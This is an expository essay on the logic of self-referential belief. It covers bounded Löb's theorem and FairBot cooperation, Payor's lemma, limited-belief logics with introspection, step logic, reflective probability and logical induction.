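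### Löb's theorem with the lengths written in

Löb's theorem does not carry over to limited proofs of a particular sentence. For any particular p and k, a consistent T can prove □_k p → p, even when it cannot prove p, because a finite check settles whether p has a proof of at most k symbols. T can prove explicit reflection for the same reason. So the reasoner can trust its short proofs of any particular sentence if it has room for the search.

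Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. By Critch's theorem, if T has a single proof that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that T proves p(k) for every k above k̂. As in the unbounded case, taking ⊥ for p(k) gives Gödel's second theorem.

To follow the lengths, take f(k) = k and assume again that E(k) = 2k. Let s be the square root of k, rounded down, and let c be a constant large enough to cover the bookkeeping. T can prove each of these lines for every k in the stated range:

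1. ψ(k) ↔ (□_s ψ(k) → p(k)). A version of the diagonal lemma supplies ψ, with one proof for all k.
2. □_(c log k) (ψ(k) → (□_s ψ(k) → p(k))). To get a particular case of line 1, one mainly has to write down k.
3. □_s ψ(k) → □_(s + c log k) (□_s ψ(k) → p(k)). From line 2, by joining proofs.
4. □_s ψ(k) → □_2s □_s ψ(k). Reflection, at a cost of 2s.
5. □_s ψ(k) → □_(3s + c log k) p(k). From lines 3 and 4, by joining proofs.
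6. □_s ψ(k) → □_k p(k), once k is large enough that 3s + c log k is at most k.
7. □_s ψ(k) → p(k), for the same k. From line 6 and the assumption.
8. ψ(k), for the same k. From lines 1 and 7.
9. □_s ψ(k), for every k above some k̂. Line 8 has a single proof for all k in its range, so each case takes at most c log k symbols, which is less than s once k is large.
10. p(k), for every k above k̂. From lines 7 and 9.

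The steps come in the same order as in the unbounded proof, and line 4 again uses positive introspection under a supposition. The budget matters in lines 6 and 9. In line 6 it must be large enough for a proof of p(k) that contains a reflection, and in line 9 the smaller allowance s must be large enough for a proof of ψ(k). If E(k) were k², the same argument would work with the cube root of k in place of the square root.

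### Two programs that wait for each other

Critch's main application is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. FairBot with budget k searches all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

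When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both proof searches must fail and both programs must defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBot with budget k cooperates with a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds one and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication, □_k p(k) → p(k), for every k from the program's code. By the bounded theorem, T proves p(k) for every k above k̂. The regress ends because each FairBot needs only a proof of how its opponent's search ends, which lines 1 to 10 provide, and does not have to follow the search step by step. If T is consistent, p(k) is also true for these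 k. The searches are finite, so if FairBot defected, T could prove that as well and would be inconsistent.

For the same reason, no opponent can exploit a FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. The programs also don't have to be identical to cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz had studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so changing a comment in one copy makes both defect. Critch extends the FairBot result to pairs of programs with different code and different budgets, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and that each allows extra symbols in the proof when its opponent is longer. If E is a constant multiple of k, 7ℓ² extra symbols are enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ symbols.

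Critch proves that k̂ exists but gives no value for it, so the theorem leaves open how large the budget must be. The value depends on the proof system, the coding, E (which Critch only estimates) and choices made within the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof up to line 8 has 10,000 symbols. By Critch's estimate, filling in a particular k then takes about 20,000 symbols, ignoring the digits of k. Line 9 therefore needs √k to be at least 20,000, so k must be at least 400 million. If we had chosen s to be k/4 instead, every line would still work, and a k of about 80,000 would be enough. Two FairBots might begin to cooperate at a smaller k than either figure, since there might be a shorter proof that doesn't use this argument.

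A FairBot that tried every string in order would not reach a proof of 20,000 symbols in any realistic time. In practice, it would need a much better search method or an opponent that supplied the proof.

### Payor's lemma

Another route to cooperation needs no extra sentence like ψ. Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Its proof uses D1 and D2 but not D3:

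1. x → (□x → x). A tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x). From line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □x → x. From line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x). D1, applied to line 3.
5. x. From line 4 and the assumption.

To use it, let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it can prove □_a x → x within k symbols. If x has a proof of a symbols, then □_a x → x has a proof only slightly longer, by line 1. If a is a little smaller than k, both programs would find that proof and cooperate, so x would be true. This short argument is itself a proof of □_a x → x. For large enough k, it fits within k symbols, so both programs find it and cooperate. The programs still refer to each other, but the argument involves no reflection on a proof under a supposition, so it avoids the extra proof length that such reflection requires.

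These programs may be less safe than FairBots. Against an opponent that always defects, x is false, and T can easily refute it. A proof of x would then give a contradiction, so □_a x → x amounts to the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction in about a symbols or fewer. If a is much smaller than k, Pudlák's upper bound implies that the program can prove this, so it will cooperate with a defector. The designer therefore has to keep a close to k. That is enough only if T cannot prove, within k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction of up to about k symbols. The known bounds don't settle whether it can.

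## Belief in levels of effort

A short proof can be hard to find, so limiting proof length does not separate what a reasoner believes at a glance from what it would believe after an hour's work. To separate the two, logicians have to let belief depend on effort. They then have to decide what the reasoner believes at a glance about the results of that hour's work.

### Explicit and implicit belief

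In the possible-worlds model of belief, an agent believes whatever is true in every situation it considers possible. If φ is true in all those situations and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is also true in all of them. So the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, and every logical truth. In this model, someone who knows the rules of sudoku and the printed digits would already know the finished grid. This problem, which Jaakko Hintikka noticed in 1962, is called logical omniscience.

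In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (1984) divides belief in two. *Explicit* belief is what the agent actually holds, and *implicit* belief is everything that follows from it. The sudoku player believes the printed digits explicitly and the solution implicitly. Levesque keeps the possible-worlds model for implicit belief and gives explicit belief a weaker logic, which uses situations that can support a sentence, its negation, both or neither. A situation that supports both p and ¬p supports "p or q" and "not p or q" even if it doesn't support q, so an agent can explicitly believe those two sentences without explicitly believing q.

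Levesque's logic left out beliefs about beliefs. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added them in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, first published in 1985, and also proposed a different logic based on awareness. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, states its definitions for knowledge:

- An agent implicitly knows φ if φ is true in every state it considers possible.
- It is aware of φ if φ belongs to its awareness set, a set of sentences that the modeller chooses for each state.
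- It explicitly knows φ if it implicitly knows φ and is aware of φ.

The awareness set can be any set of sentences. Suppose its only member, in every state, is "the parcel arrives by Thursday", and that this sentence is true in every state the agent considers possible. The agent then explicitly knows that the parcel arrives by Thursday. The sentence "I explicitly know that the parcel arrives by Thursday" is also true in all those states, so the agent implicitly knows it. But that sentence isn't in the awareness set, so the agent does not explicitly know that it knows.

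If two further conditions hold, explicit knowledge has positive introspection whenever implicit knowledge does. First, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic statement in it. "I know that the parcel arrives by Thursday" contains the same basic statement as "the parcel arrives by Thursday", so an agent aware of one is aware of the other. Second, agents know what they are aware of.

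Negative introspection still fails, but only for sentences that the agent has never thought of. In an example of Schipper's, the owner of a firm has thought of a possible lawsuit against it, but a potential buyer has not. Neither knows whether the lawsuit will happen. Only the owner knows that he does not know, because the sentence "I do not know whether there will be a lawsuit" mentions the lawsuit, which the buyer has never thought of. The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini used this idea to define being aware of φ as either knowing φ or knowing that one does not know it.

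Awareness sets allow almost any pattern of explicit knowledge but explain little of it. Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991), in *Memory, Reason, and Time*, complain that it is unclear how a sentence comes to be missing from the set. If awareness just means having thought of something, the sudoku player who wonders whether the top left corner is a 7 is aware of that sentence, and so explicitly knows it if it follows from the printed digits. To prevent this, the modeller has to leave out of the set whatever the player cannot work out, which is what the logic was supposed to describe. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) instead allows an agent to be aware of something it implicitly knows without knowing it explicitly, because in its logic the worlds an agent can tell apart depend on its awareness. Its example is a geometry problem that some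 students solve and others don't, depending on which of the facts they have learned come to mind.

### Looking back one step

These logics describe a finished set of beliefs, however small. Step logic instead follows the reasoner through time. The reasoner starts with no beliefs. At each step, it applies its rules once to its beliefs from the previous step and adds anything it has just observed. If it believes φ and φ → ψ at step 5, it believes ψ at step 6 and not before. It has finitely many beliefs at every step.

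Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, explain why such a reasoner has to wait a step before concluding that it does not believe φ. Suppose that at step 5 it looked through its beliefs, found no φ, and added "I do not believe φ at step 5" to the beliefs of that same step. The addition would change the set it had just inspected. Infinitely many sentences are also missing from that set, so recording every absence would make the set infinite.

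Their rule avoids both problems. If the reasoner does not believe φ at one step, but φ occurs as part of something it does believe at that step, then at the next step it concludes that it did not believe φ a step ago. It draws no such conclusion about sentences it has never come across.

A reasoner can check that it does not believe φ at a given step by searching a finite list once, which takes little computation. The conclusion is safe because the list is complete when the reasoner searches it, and the conclusion applies only to that step. "I did not believe φ at step 5" stays true even if the reasoner proves φ at step 6. By contrast, ¬□φ rules out every proof of φ the reasoner could ever find.

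The basic rules include no counterpart for beliefs the reasoner does have. A reasoner that believed φ at step 5 does not automatically conclude at step 6 that it did, although a designer can add axioms for this. By default, then, it notices only which beliefs it lacks, the reverse of a reasoner that satisfies only D1.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis test the rule on a problem of Robert Moore's, in which a man reasons that he has no brother because he would know if he had one. His premise is "if I did not believe a moment ago that I have a brother, I have none". If he has no other relevant beliefs, he notices at step 2 that he did not believe at step 1 that he had a brother, and concludes at step 3 that he has none. If he already believes at step 1 that he has one, the rule doesn't apply. The interesting case is when he is about to find out that he has a brother, because he believes at step 1 that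 his parents have two sons and that if they do, he has a brother.

1. At step 2 he concludes that he has a brother, and also that he did not believe this at step 1.
2. At step 3 the second conclusion leads him to believe that he has no brother. He still believes that he has one.
3. At step 4 he notices the contradiction.
4. At step 5 he carries neither belief forward. But he still has the premises about his parents' sons, so he concludes again that he has a brother. He cannot conclude again that he has none, because for that he would need to have lacked the belief a moment ago, and he had it.

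In an ordinary logic, the contradiction at step 3 would imply every sentence. This reasoner draws consequences only one step at a time, and it removes the contradiction before it has drawn many.

The good outcome depends on how the designer words the premise. In ordinary logic, "if it is now step n and I did not believe φ at step n − 1, then not φ" is equivalent to "if it is now step n, then if I did not believe φ at step n − 1, not φ". With the second wording, the man derives the inner conditional at step 3, "if I did not believe at step 1 that I have a brother, I have none". He keeps this conditional because it no longer mentions the present. It will always be true that he lacked the belief at step 1, so he goes on concluding that he has no brother. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this a dangling time parameter and had no general solution for it.

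The idea came from a program with a small working memory, which Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe. It held a large store of beliefs but reasoned only with the few in its current focus. Eight was the smallest number that worked across several kinds of task, and larger numbers brought no advantage. The program could introspect quickly because it searched only those eight items, for instance for a sentence and its negation. Two contradictory beliefs could therefore sit in the large store undetected and without causing trouble.

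In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues later renamed the approach and applied it to tasks such as planning against a deadline. Such a reasoner has a nearly perfect record of what it has failed to conclude so far, but it cannot predict from that record what it will conclude later.

### Three-valued worlds and rounds of resolution

Levesque and Gerhard Lakemeyer measure reasoning by effort rather than time. Lakemeyer and Levesque (2020), in *A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds*, write B₀φ for what a reasoner believes with almost no effort, B₁φ for what it believes with a little more, and so on. That logic covers only beliefs about the world. Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026), in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, add beliefs about beliefs to its propositional part.

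Each world in this logic gives every basic statement one of three values: true, false, or both. A world supports a basic statement p if p is true or both there, and supports ¬p if p is false or both. It supports "φ or ψ" if it supports at least one of them, and "φ and ψ" if it supports both. The state contains every world that supports all the reasoner's premises, and the reasoner believes φ at level 0 if every world in the state supports φ.

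Take a reasoner with two premises: if the parcel went by road, it arrives by Thursday, and if it did not go by road, it arrives by Thursday. Let p be "it went by road" and q "it arrives by Thursday". The premises are then (¬p or q) and (p or q), and q follows from them. Of the nine possible worlds, seven support both premises:

| | q true | q both | q false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true | in | in | out |
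| p both | in | in | in |
| p false | in | in | out |

In one world, p is both true and false, and q is only false. This world supports the first premise because it supports ¬p, and the second because it supports p. It does not support q, so the reasoner does not believe q at level 0.

We get from one level to the next by removing worlds. A world rules out the basic statements and negations that it does not support. We remove a world w if some basic statement has the value "both" in every world in the state that rules out at least what w rules out, including w itself. We remove the odd world in the table because it rules out only q, no other world in the state rules out q, and p has the value "both" in it. In effect, the parcel could miss Thursday only if it both did and did not go by road. The other six worlds remain, and all six support q, so the reasoner believes q at level 1.

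Removing worlds corresponds exactly to resolution, a familiar method of proof that takes us from "A or p" and "B or not p" to "A or B". With the two premises here, it gives "q or q", which is q. One round of resolution applies the rule once to every suitable pair of sentences on the list and adds the results. Lakemeyer and Levesque proved in earlier work that the worlds left after k removals are exactly those that support everything on the list after k rounds. The reasoner believes a sentence at some level if and only if the sentence follows from its premises.

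A level therefore measures the depth of a proof, not its length. Suppose the premises are p₀ and a chain of a thousand conditionals, p₀ → p₁, p₁ → p₂ and so on. A step-by-step proof of p₁₀₀₀ uses modus ponens a thousand times. But the first round also joins neighbouring conditionals, giving p₀ → p₂ for example, and each further round doubles the number of steps that one conditional can cover. Ten rounds are enough, so the reasoner believes p₁₀₀₀ at level 10.

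A reasoner with the contradictory premises p and ¬p believes both at level 0, because p has the value "both" in every world of its state, but it doesn't believe an unrelated q. At level 1, its state contains no worlds. The reasoner then believes every sentence, because no world is left that fails to support it.

### What a level can see of the others

At level k, the reasoner can work out what it believes at level k and below, since this needs no extra effort. In the parcel example, it believes at level 0 that it does not believe q at level 0. At level 1 it believes q. It also believes, at level 1, that it believes q at level 1 and that it does not believe q at level 0.

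For a higher level j, however, the reasoner hasn't yet done the work of removing worlds, so it can assume only that the worlds left at level j will be some of those it has now. It believes Bⱼα only if every possible selection of its present worlds would make it believe α, and it believes ¬Bⱼα only if no selection would.

At level 0, the reasoner therefore believes neither B₁q (that it believes q at level 1) nor ¬B₁q, although B₁q is true. It would believe q at level 1 if only worlds that support q stayed, but not if all seven stayed.

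Lakemeyer and Levesque prove the general versions, for every level k, every higher level j and every α:

- If the reasoner believes α at level k, it believes at level k that it does.
- If it does not believe α at level k, it believes at level k that it does not.
- If it believes α at level k, it believes at level k that it will still believe α at level j.
- If it does not believe α at level k, it has no view at level k on whether it believes α at level j.
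- It never believes at level k that it does not believe α at level j.

The first two are full positive and negative introspection. Negative introspection is possible because the reasoner has to check only a fixed number of rounds of resolution. A reasoner that believes all the consequences of arithmetic would have to solve the halting problem to have negative introspection.

The last result holds even when α is a contradiction. The reasoner would believe everything if the selection of worlds were empty, and it can't exclude that selection without doing more work. So it never rules out that harder thinking will lead it to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem has a similar effect on a reasoner that believes arithmetic, but this result does not involve self-reference and applies only to higher levels of effort. If the reasoner does not believe ⊥ at level k, it believes at level k that it does not.

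Their 2013 logic went to the other extreme. If a reasoner believes α at level 8, it already believes at level 0 that it does, and likewise if it does not believe α at level 8, it believes at level 0 that it does not. It would therefore know the results of all its harder thinking with almost no effort. Lakemeyer and Levesque now regard this as much too strong, and they are surely right. But a logic in which reasoners have no view at all about those results is too weak to describe people, who can often tell that they could solve a particular sudoku in half an hour.

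The new logic has another odd consequence. In the parcel example, the reasoner does not believe at level 0 that it either believes q at level 1 or doesn't, though that is a tautology. Ordinary tautologies cause no such trouble, and it does believe that the parcel either went by road or didn't. The reason is easiest to see from the procedure for computing whether the reasoner believes some sentence α at level k:

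1. Find a belief inside α that contains no further beliefs. If its level is k or lower, compute whether the reasoner has it, and replace it with "true" or "false".
2. If its level is higher than k, check whether the reasoner already believes the same thing at level k. If so, replace the belief with "true". If not, replace it with a new basic statement that appears nowhere else.
3. Repeat until no beliefs are left, and check whether the reasoner believes the result at level k.

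In "I believe q at level 1 or I do not believe q at level 1", the two occurrences of the belief are replaced with different new statements, r and s. This gives "r or not s", which the reasoner has no reason to believe.

If the level and the size of α are fixed, and each premise is short, the procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the premises, but the polynomial grows quickly with the level. A thousand premises form about half a million pairs, so one round could add up to half a million sentences, and a second could bring the total to over a hundred billion. Short premises combine far less often than that, but the polynomial bound is still useful mainly at the lowest levels.

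### The price of assuming consistency

It seems harmless to let the reasoner assume that its premises are consistent, especially if someone has guaranteed this. To build in this assumption, Lakemeyer and Levesque require the reasoner's state, and every selection of worlds it considers, to contain at least one ordinary world, where each basic statement is either true or false but not both. Excluding only the empty selection would not be enough, because a world where p is both true and false supports the contradiction "p and not p".

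The reasoner can then do full logical reasoning at level 0. Let ψ be any consequence of its premises, however hard to prove, and suppose the reasoner asks at level 0 whether it might believe ¬ψ at level 1. Every selection it considers contains an ordinary world where the premises are true. In that world ψ is true and ¬ψ has no support, so the reasoner would not believe ¬ψ under any selection. It therefore believes at level 0 that it does not believe ¬ψ at level 1. If ψ is not a consequence, there is an ordinary world where the premises are true and ψ is false. A selection containing only that world is permitted, so the reasoner does not have this level-0 belief.

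A sudoku player who reasoned like this might not believe at a glance that the corner is a 7. But if 7 is the right digit, the player would believe at a glance that a little more thought will not lead them to rule out 7, and would not believe this about any other digit. The entire solution could therefore be worked out from the player's beliefs about their own beliefs. Deciding what follows from a set of propositional premises is coNP-complete, so unless P = NP no program can always compute such beliefs in polynomial time.

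### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Löb's proof needs a self-referential sentence, and the language of this logic has none. It has only basic statements, "not", "or" and the operators B₀, B₁ and so on, so a belief can only be about a shorter sentence written out inside it. D2 also fails at each level. For example, a reasoner whose premises are p and p → q believes both at level 0 but does not believe q at that level. In a richer language with self-reference, one would have to count the rounds needed for each line of Löb's proof, much as Critch counted symbols.

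Löb's theorem does not stop this reasoner from trusting itself. At every level k it believes, for every α, "if I believe α at level k, then α". This follows from negative introspection. If it believes α, it believes the conditional because it believes the consequent. If it does not believe α, it believes that it does not, and so believes the conditional because it believes the antecedent is false. Smullyan would call this reasoner conceited, but it can still be consistent.

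The trust does not extend to higher levels. In the parcel example, the reasoner does not believe at level 0 that q is true if it believes q at level 1, because the odd world in the table does not support q, and at level 0 no world supports "I do not believe q at level 1". So the reasoner trusts the conclusions it has already reached but not those it would reach with more work, even though the logic guarantees that the latter follow from its premises.

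## Degrees of belief about one's own beliefs

The reasoners discussed so far either believe a sentence or don't. A reasoner with degrees of belief can also be 80% sure of something, including a claim about how sure it is. This helps with sentences like Gödel's, since the reasoner no longer has to choose between believing them and not believing them, but only if it gives up knowing its own probabilities exactly.

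### A sentence about its own probability

Let P(φ), a number from 0 to 1, be the reasoner's probability for the sentence φ. P is *coherent* if it assigns 1 to every sentence T proves and 0 to every sentence T refutes, and if P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true. Sentences that T proves equivalent then have equal probabilities. The language also has a symbol for P, so the reasoner can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

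The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ that T proves equivalent to "P(λ) < 0.8", so λ means "my probability for this sentence is below 0.8". Suppose the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly, so that it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of the form "P(φ) < 0.8" or "P(φ) ≥ 0.8".

1. If P(λ) is below 0.8, the reasoner is certain that it is. But that is what λ means, so P(λ) = 1.
2. If P(λ) is 0.8 or more, the reasoner is certain of that too. But that is what ¬λ means, so P(λ) = 0.

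Each case contradicts itself, and the same happens with any other threshold between 0 and 1.

Line 2 is a kind of negative introspection, but giving it up is not enough to avoid contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that some very basic laws of probability become inconsistent when one adds only the principle "if I am certain of φ, I am certain that I am certain of φ". Suppose a sentence is equivalent to "I am not certain of this sentence". A reasoner that was certain of it would also be certain that it was certain, and so certain of the sentence's negation. No coherent reasoner is certain of both, so the reasoner is not certain of the sentence. But the reasoner has now proved the sentence, so it is certain of it after all. KD45 led to a contradiction for the same reason. The laws of probability imply that one is never certain of a contradiction, so a reasoner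 that accepts them about itself accepts that it is consistent.

### Knowing one's probabilities to within any error

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep almost all of this self-knowledge, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Christiano brought the idea to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and the four of them worked it into a result there. Alfred Tarski had proved that an expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate. It can, however, contain its own "subjective probability" function, as MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) puts it. For some coherent P, the following holds for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

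if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is the function itself outside the quotation marks and the symbol for it in the reasoner's language inside them. So the reasoner is certain of each of its probabilities to within any positive error, however small, but it need not be certain of the exact value.

If P(λ) were below 0.8, the reasoner would be certain of this (take a = −1), and line 1 would give a contradiction. If P(λ) were above 0.8, the argument in line 2 would give one. So P(λ) is exactly 0.8, and in this case the principle doesn't determine what probability the reasoner gives to "P(λ) < 0.8". The reasoner is certain that P(λ) lies between 0.799 and 0.801, but it gives a probability of 80% to the false statement that P(λ) is below 0.8. In the possibilities where P(λ) is below 0.8, the difference is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. It is therefore infinitesimal, too small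 for the reasoner to measure, and again involves non-standard numbers like those in U's models.

The strict inequalities matter because using "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" as the principle's condition would bring the contradiction back. A reader of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a post about the paper, pointed to a version with this slip. P(λ) = 0.8 satisfies 0.8 ≤ P(λ) ≤ 1, so the reasoner would be certain that P(λ) is above 0.8, and hence certain of ¬λ.

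To prove that a suitable P exists, start with any coherent P and let F(P) be the set of coherent distributions that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". A distribution in F(P) describes P correctly, but may itself differ from P. We want a P that belongs to its own F(P). Any mixture of coherent distributions is coherent, and so is any limit of them. An infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees such a P, provided F meets three conditions:

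1. F(P) is never empty. Take a model of T and let the symbol P stand for the function P in it. The distribution that is certain of everything true in this model belongs to F(P). (This works because T's own axioms don't mention P.)
2. F(P) contains every mixture of its members, because two distributions that are certain of a statement remain certain of it when mixed.
3. F makes no jumps. Suppose that P₁, P₂, ... approach P, that each Qₙ belongs to F(Pₙ), and that Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n. So Qₙ is certain of "a < P(φ) < b" for all large n, and therefore Q is too.

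The third condition would fail for exact statements such as "at most 0.8". The numbers 0.81, 0.801, 0.8001 and so on approach 0.8, which satisfies that statement, but none of them satisfies it.

Kakutani's theorem gives no way to find P, and no program could compute it, because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes, no computable distribution is coherent. A program that computed a coherent P could separate the sentences T proves, which have probability 1, from those T refutes, which have probability 0. No program can do this for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. A reasoner might have a coherent P after thinking forever.

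Even then, the reasoner could not believe that it satisfies the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proves that the reasoner must give probability 0 to the sentence "P is coherent and satisfies the principle for all φ, a and b". The reasoner can follow the argument that such a P would have P(λ) = 0.8, which would make λ false. Since it gives λ a probability of 0.8, it can give the sentence about itself at most 0.2. A version of λ with the threshold 0.99 lowers this limit to 0.01, and the limit approaches 0 as the threshold approaches 1. The difference between D1 and D3 therefore remains when beliefs have degrees. For any single φ, the reasoner can be certain of a slightly blurred version of the principle. Commenters on the post suspect that it cannot believe even the blurred version for all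 sentences at once if the blur is small enough.

One could instead leave some sentences without an exact probability. *How to express self-referential probability* does this, and it may tell us only that such a sentence's probability lies somewhere from 0 to 1. Introspection is then consistent if it is stated with a truth predicate, as a principle about which claims about probabilities are true. Christiano and colleagues object to the corresponding treatment of truth because it sets no limit on how many sentences end up undefined. The lack of a limit seems just as awkward for a reasoner that wants to know how confident it is.

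Randomness can serve the same purpose as the 80%. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an oracle that programs can ask whether a given program returns 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks this about itself, with p = 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals p.

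### A market in sentences

A reasoner that has to stop thinking at some point needs probabilities it can compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces the single perfect P with a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of theorems, which by day n might include every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n, and also the price in dollars at which anyone can buy or sell a share that pays $1 if φ is true.

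A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, in time polynomial in n on day n. The strategy can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. To value the trader's holdings before all the proofs are in, we look at each *plausible world*, an assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the prover's list true. Let Vₙ(W) be the value in world W of all the trader's trades up to day n, counting the cash it has spent and received. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

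{Vₙ(W) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that the trader makes unlimited gains at a limited risk. A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has risked about t/2 dollars, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. Traders also don't need to know what is true. If φ is priced below ¬¬φ, a trader can buy φ and sell ¬¬φ without knowing what φ means.

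The strategies must depend continuously on the prices. If a trader bought λ at any price below 80 cents and sold it at 80 cents or more, no price would be stable. If its buy order shrinks gradually as the price nears 80 cents and then turns into a sell order, there is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to build a logical inductor. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all traders into one firm, with a budget for each, and then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing in any world. No single trader can exploit the market, because the firm would then exploit it too.

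The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. More usefully, the inductor can assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, ... in polynomial time, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. The inductor learns the pattern because otherwise a trader could use it to keep buying true sentences at too low a price.

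### Today's probabilities, and the case of 80%

The theorem on introspection applies this to sentences about the prices themselves. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, and let aₙ and bₙ be thresholds that a program can likewise produce, possibly from the prices. For every such sequence of positive margins δₙ that shrinks to 0, there are positive errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that for every n:

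- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) ≤ aₙ − δₙ or Pₙ(φₙ) ≥ bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 and 1, and the margin on some late day is 0.01. A reasoner that assigns φₙ a probability of 0.75 is nearly certain that its probability is above 0.7, and one that assigns 0.65 is nearly certain that it is not. The theorem guarantees nothing for probabilities between 0.69 and 0.71.

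The theorem shows that the reasoner's errors shrink to 0, but it doesn't bound how long that takes. This is weaker than the phrase "for every n" suggests. The proof defines εₙ as the reasoner's actual error on day n plus 1/n, so the inequality holds trivially on any given day.

The second half amounts to approximate negative introspection. It doesn't conflict with the halting problem, because Pₙ(φₙ) is the result of a finite computation. Step logic also relied on finite computation, but its reasoner had to wait a step before describing its own beliefs. An inductor can have accurate beliefs about its probabilities on the same day because the theorem allows a little error.

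For each n, let λₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(λₙ) < 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(λₙ) converges to 0.8, and that the same holds for any other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of λₙ were 70 cents on infinitely many days. λₙ would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy shares for 70 cents that would eventually be worth $1. If the price were 90 cents on infinitely many days, λₙ would be false each time, and a trader could sell shares for 90 cents that would never pay out. Either trader would exploit the market. The same argument applies if the price is at least some fixed distance from 80 cents on infinitely many days.

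Each λₙ is still either true or false, so it is true if the price on day n is 0.7999999 and false if it is 0.8. The introspection theorem implies that the price eventually stays within δₙ of 0.8 for every sequence of margins the theorem covers, even δₙ = 1/2ⁿ, because outside the margin the reasoner would be nearly certain of λₙ or of its negation. No trader can act on so small a difference, but traders can track how often the sentences are true. The proportion of true sentences among λ₁, ..., λₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, although Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim that it settles there. In the 2013 result, 80% was the probability that the reasoner was infinitesimally below the threshold, whereas here the reasoner is below it by a tiny but ordinary amount on roughly 80% of days over suitably long stretches.

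Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being questioned by a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. As 10 approaches, you have reason to doubt the claim if your confidence in it is growing, and reason to believe it if your confidence is falling.

### Consistency, one length at a time

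A proof that T has no contradiction of up to k symbols gets longer as k grows. A logical inductor over T does not need such a proof, because it assigns the statement a probability instead. If T is consistent and f is any computable function, however fast it grows, then Pₙ(¬□_f(n) ⊥) approaches 1 as n increases. The formula ¬□_f(n) ⊥ contains a definition of f, so it stays short even when f(n) is too large to write out. The same inductor also assigns probabilities approaching 1 to the corresponding statements about any other consistent theory with a mechanical list of axioms. This includes T + Con(T) if that theory is consistent, although Pudlák conjectured that T has no short proofs of the finite consistency statements for T + Con(T).

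This alone isn't impressive, since a reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would do just as well. But the inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a program can write out a sequence of inconsistent theories in polynomial time, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for the prover to have found them.

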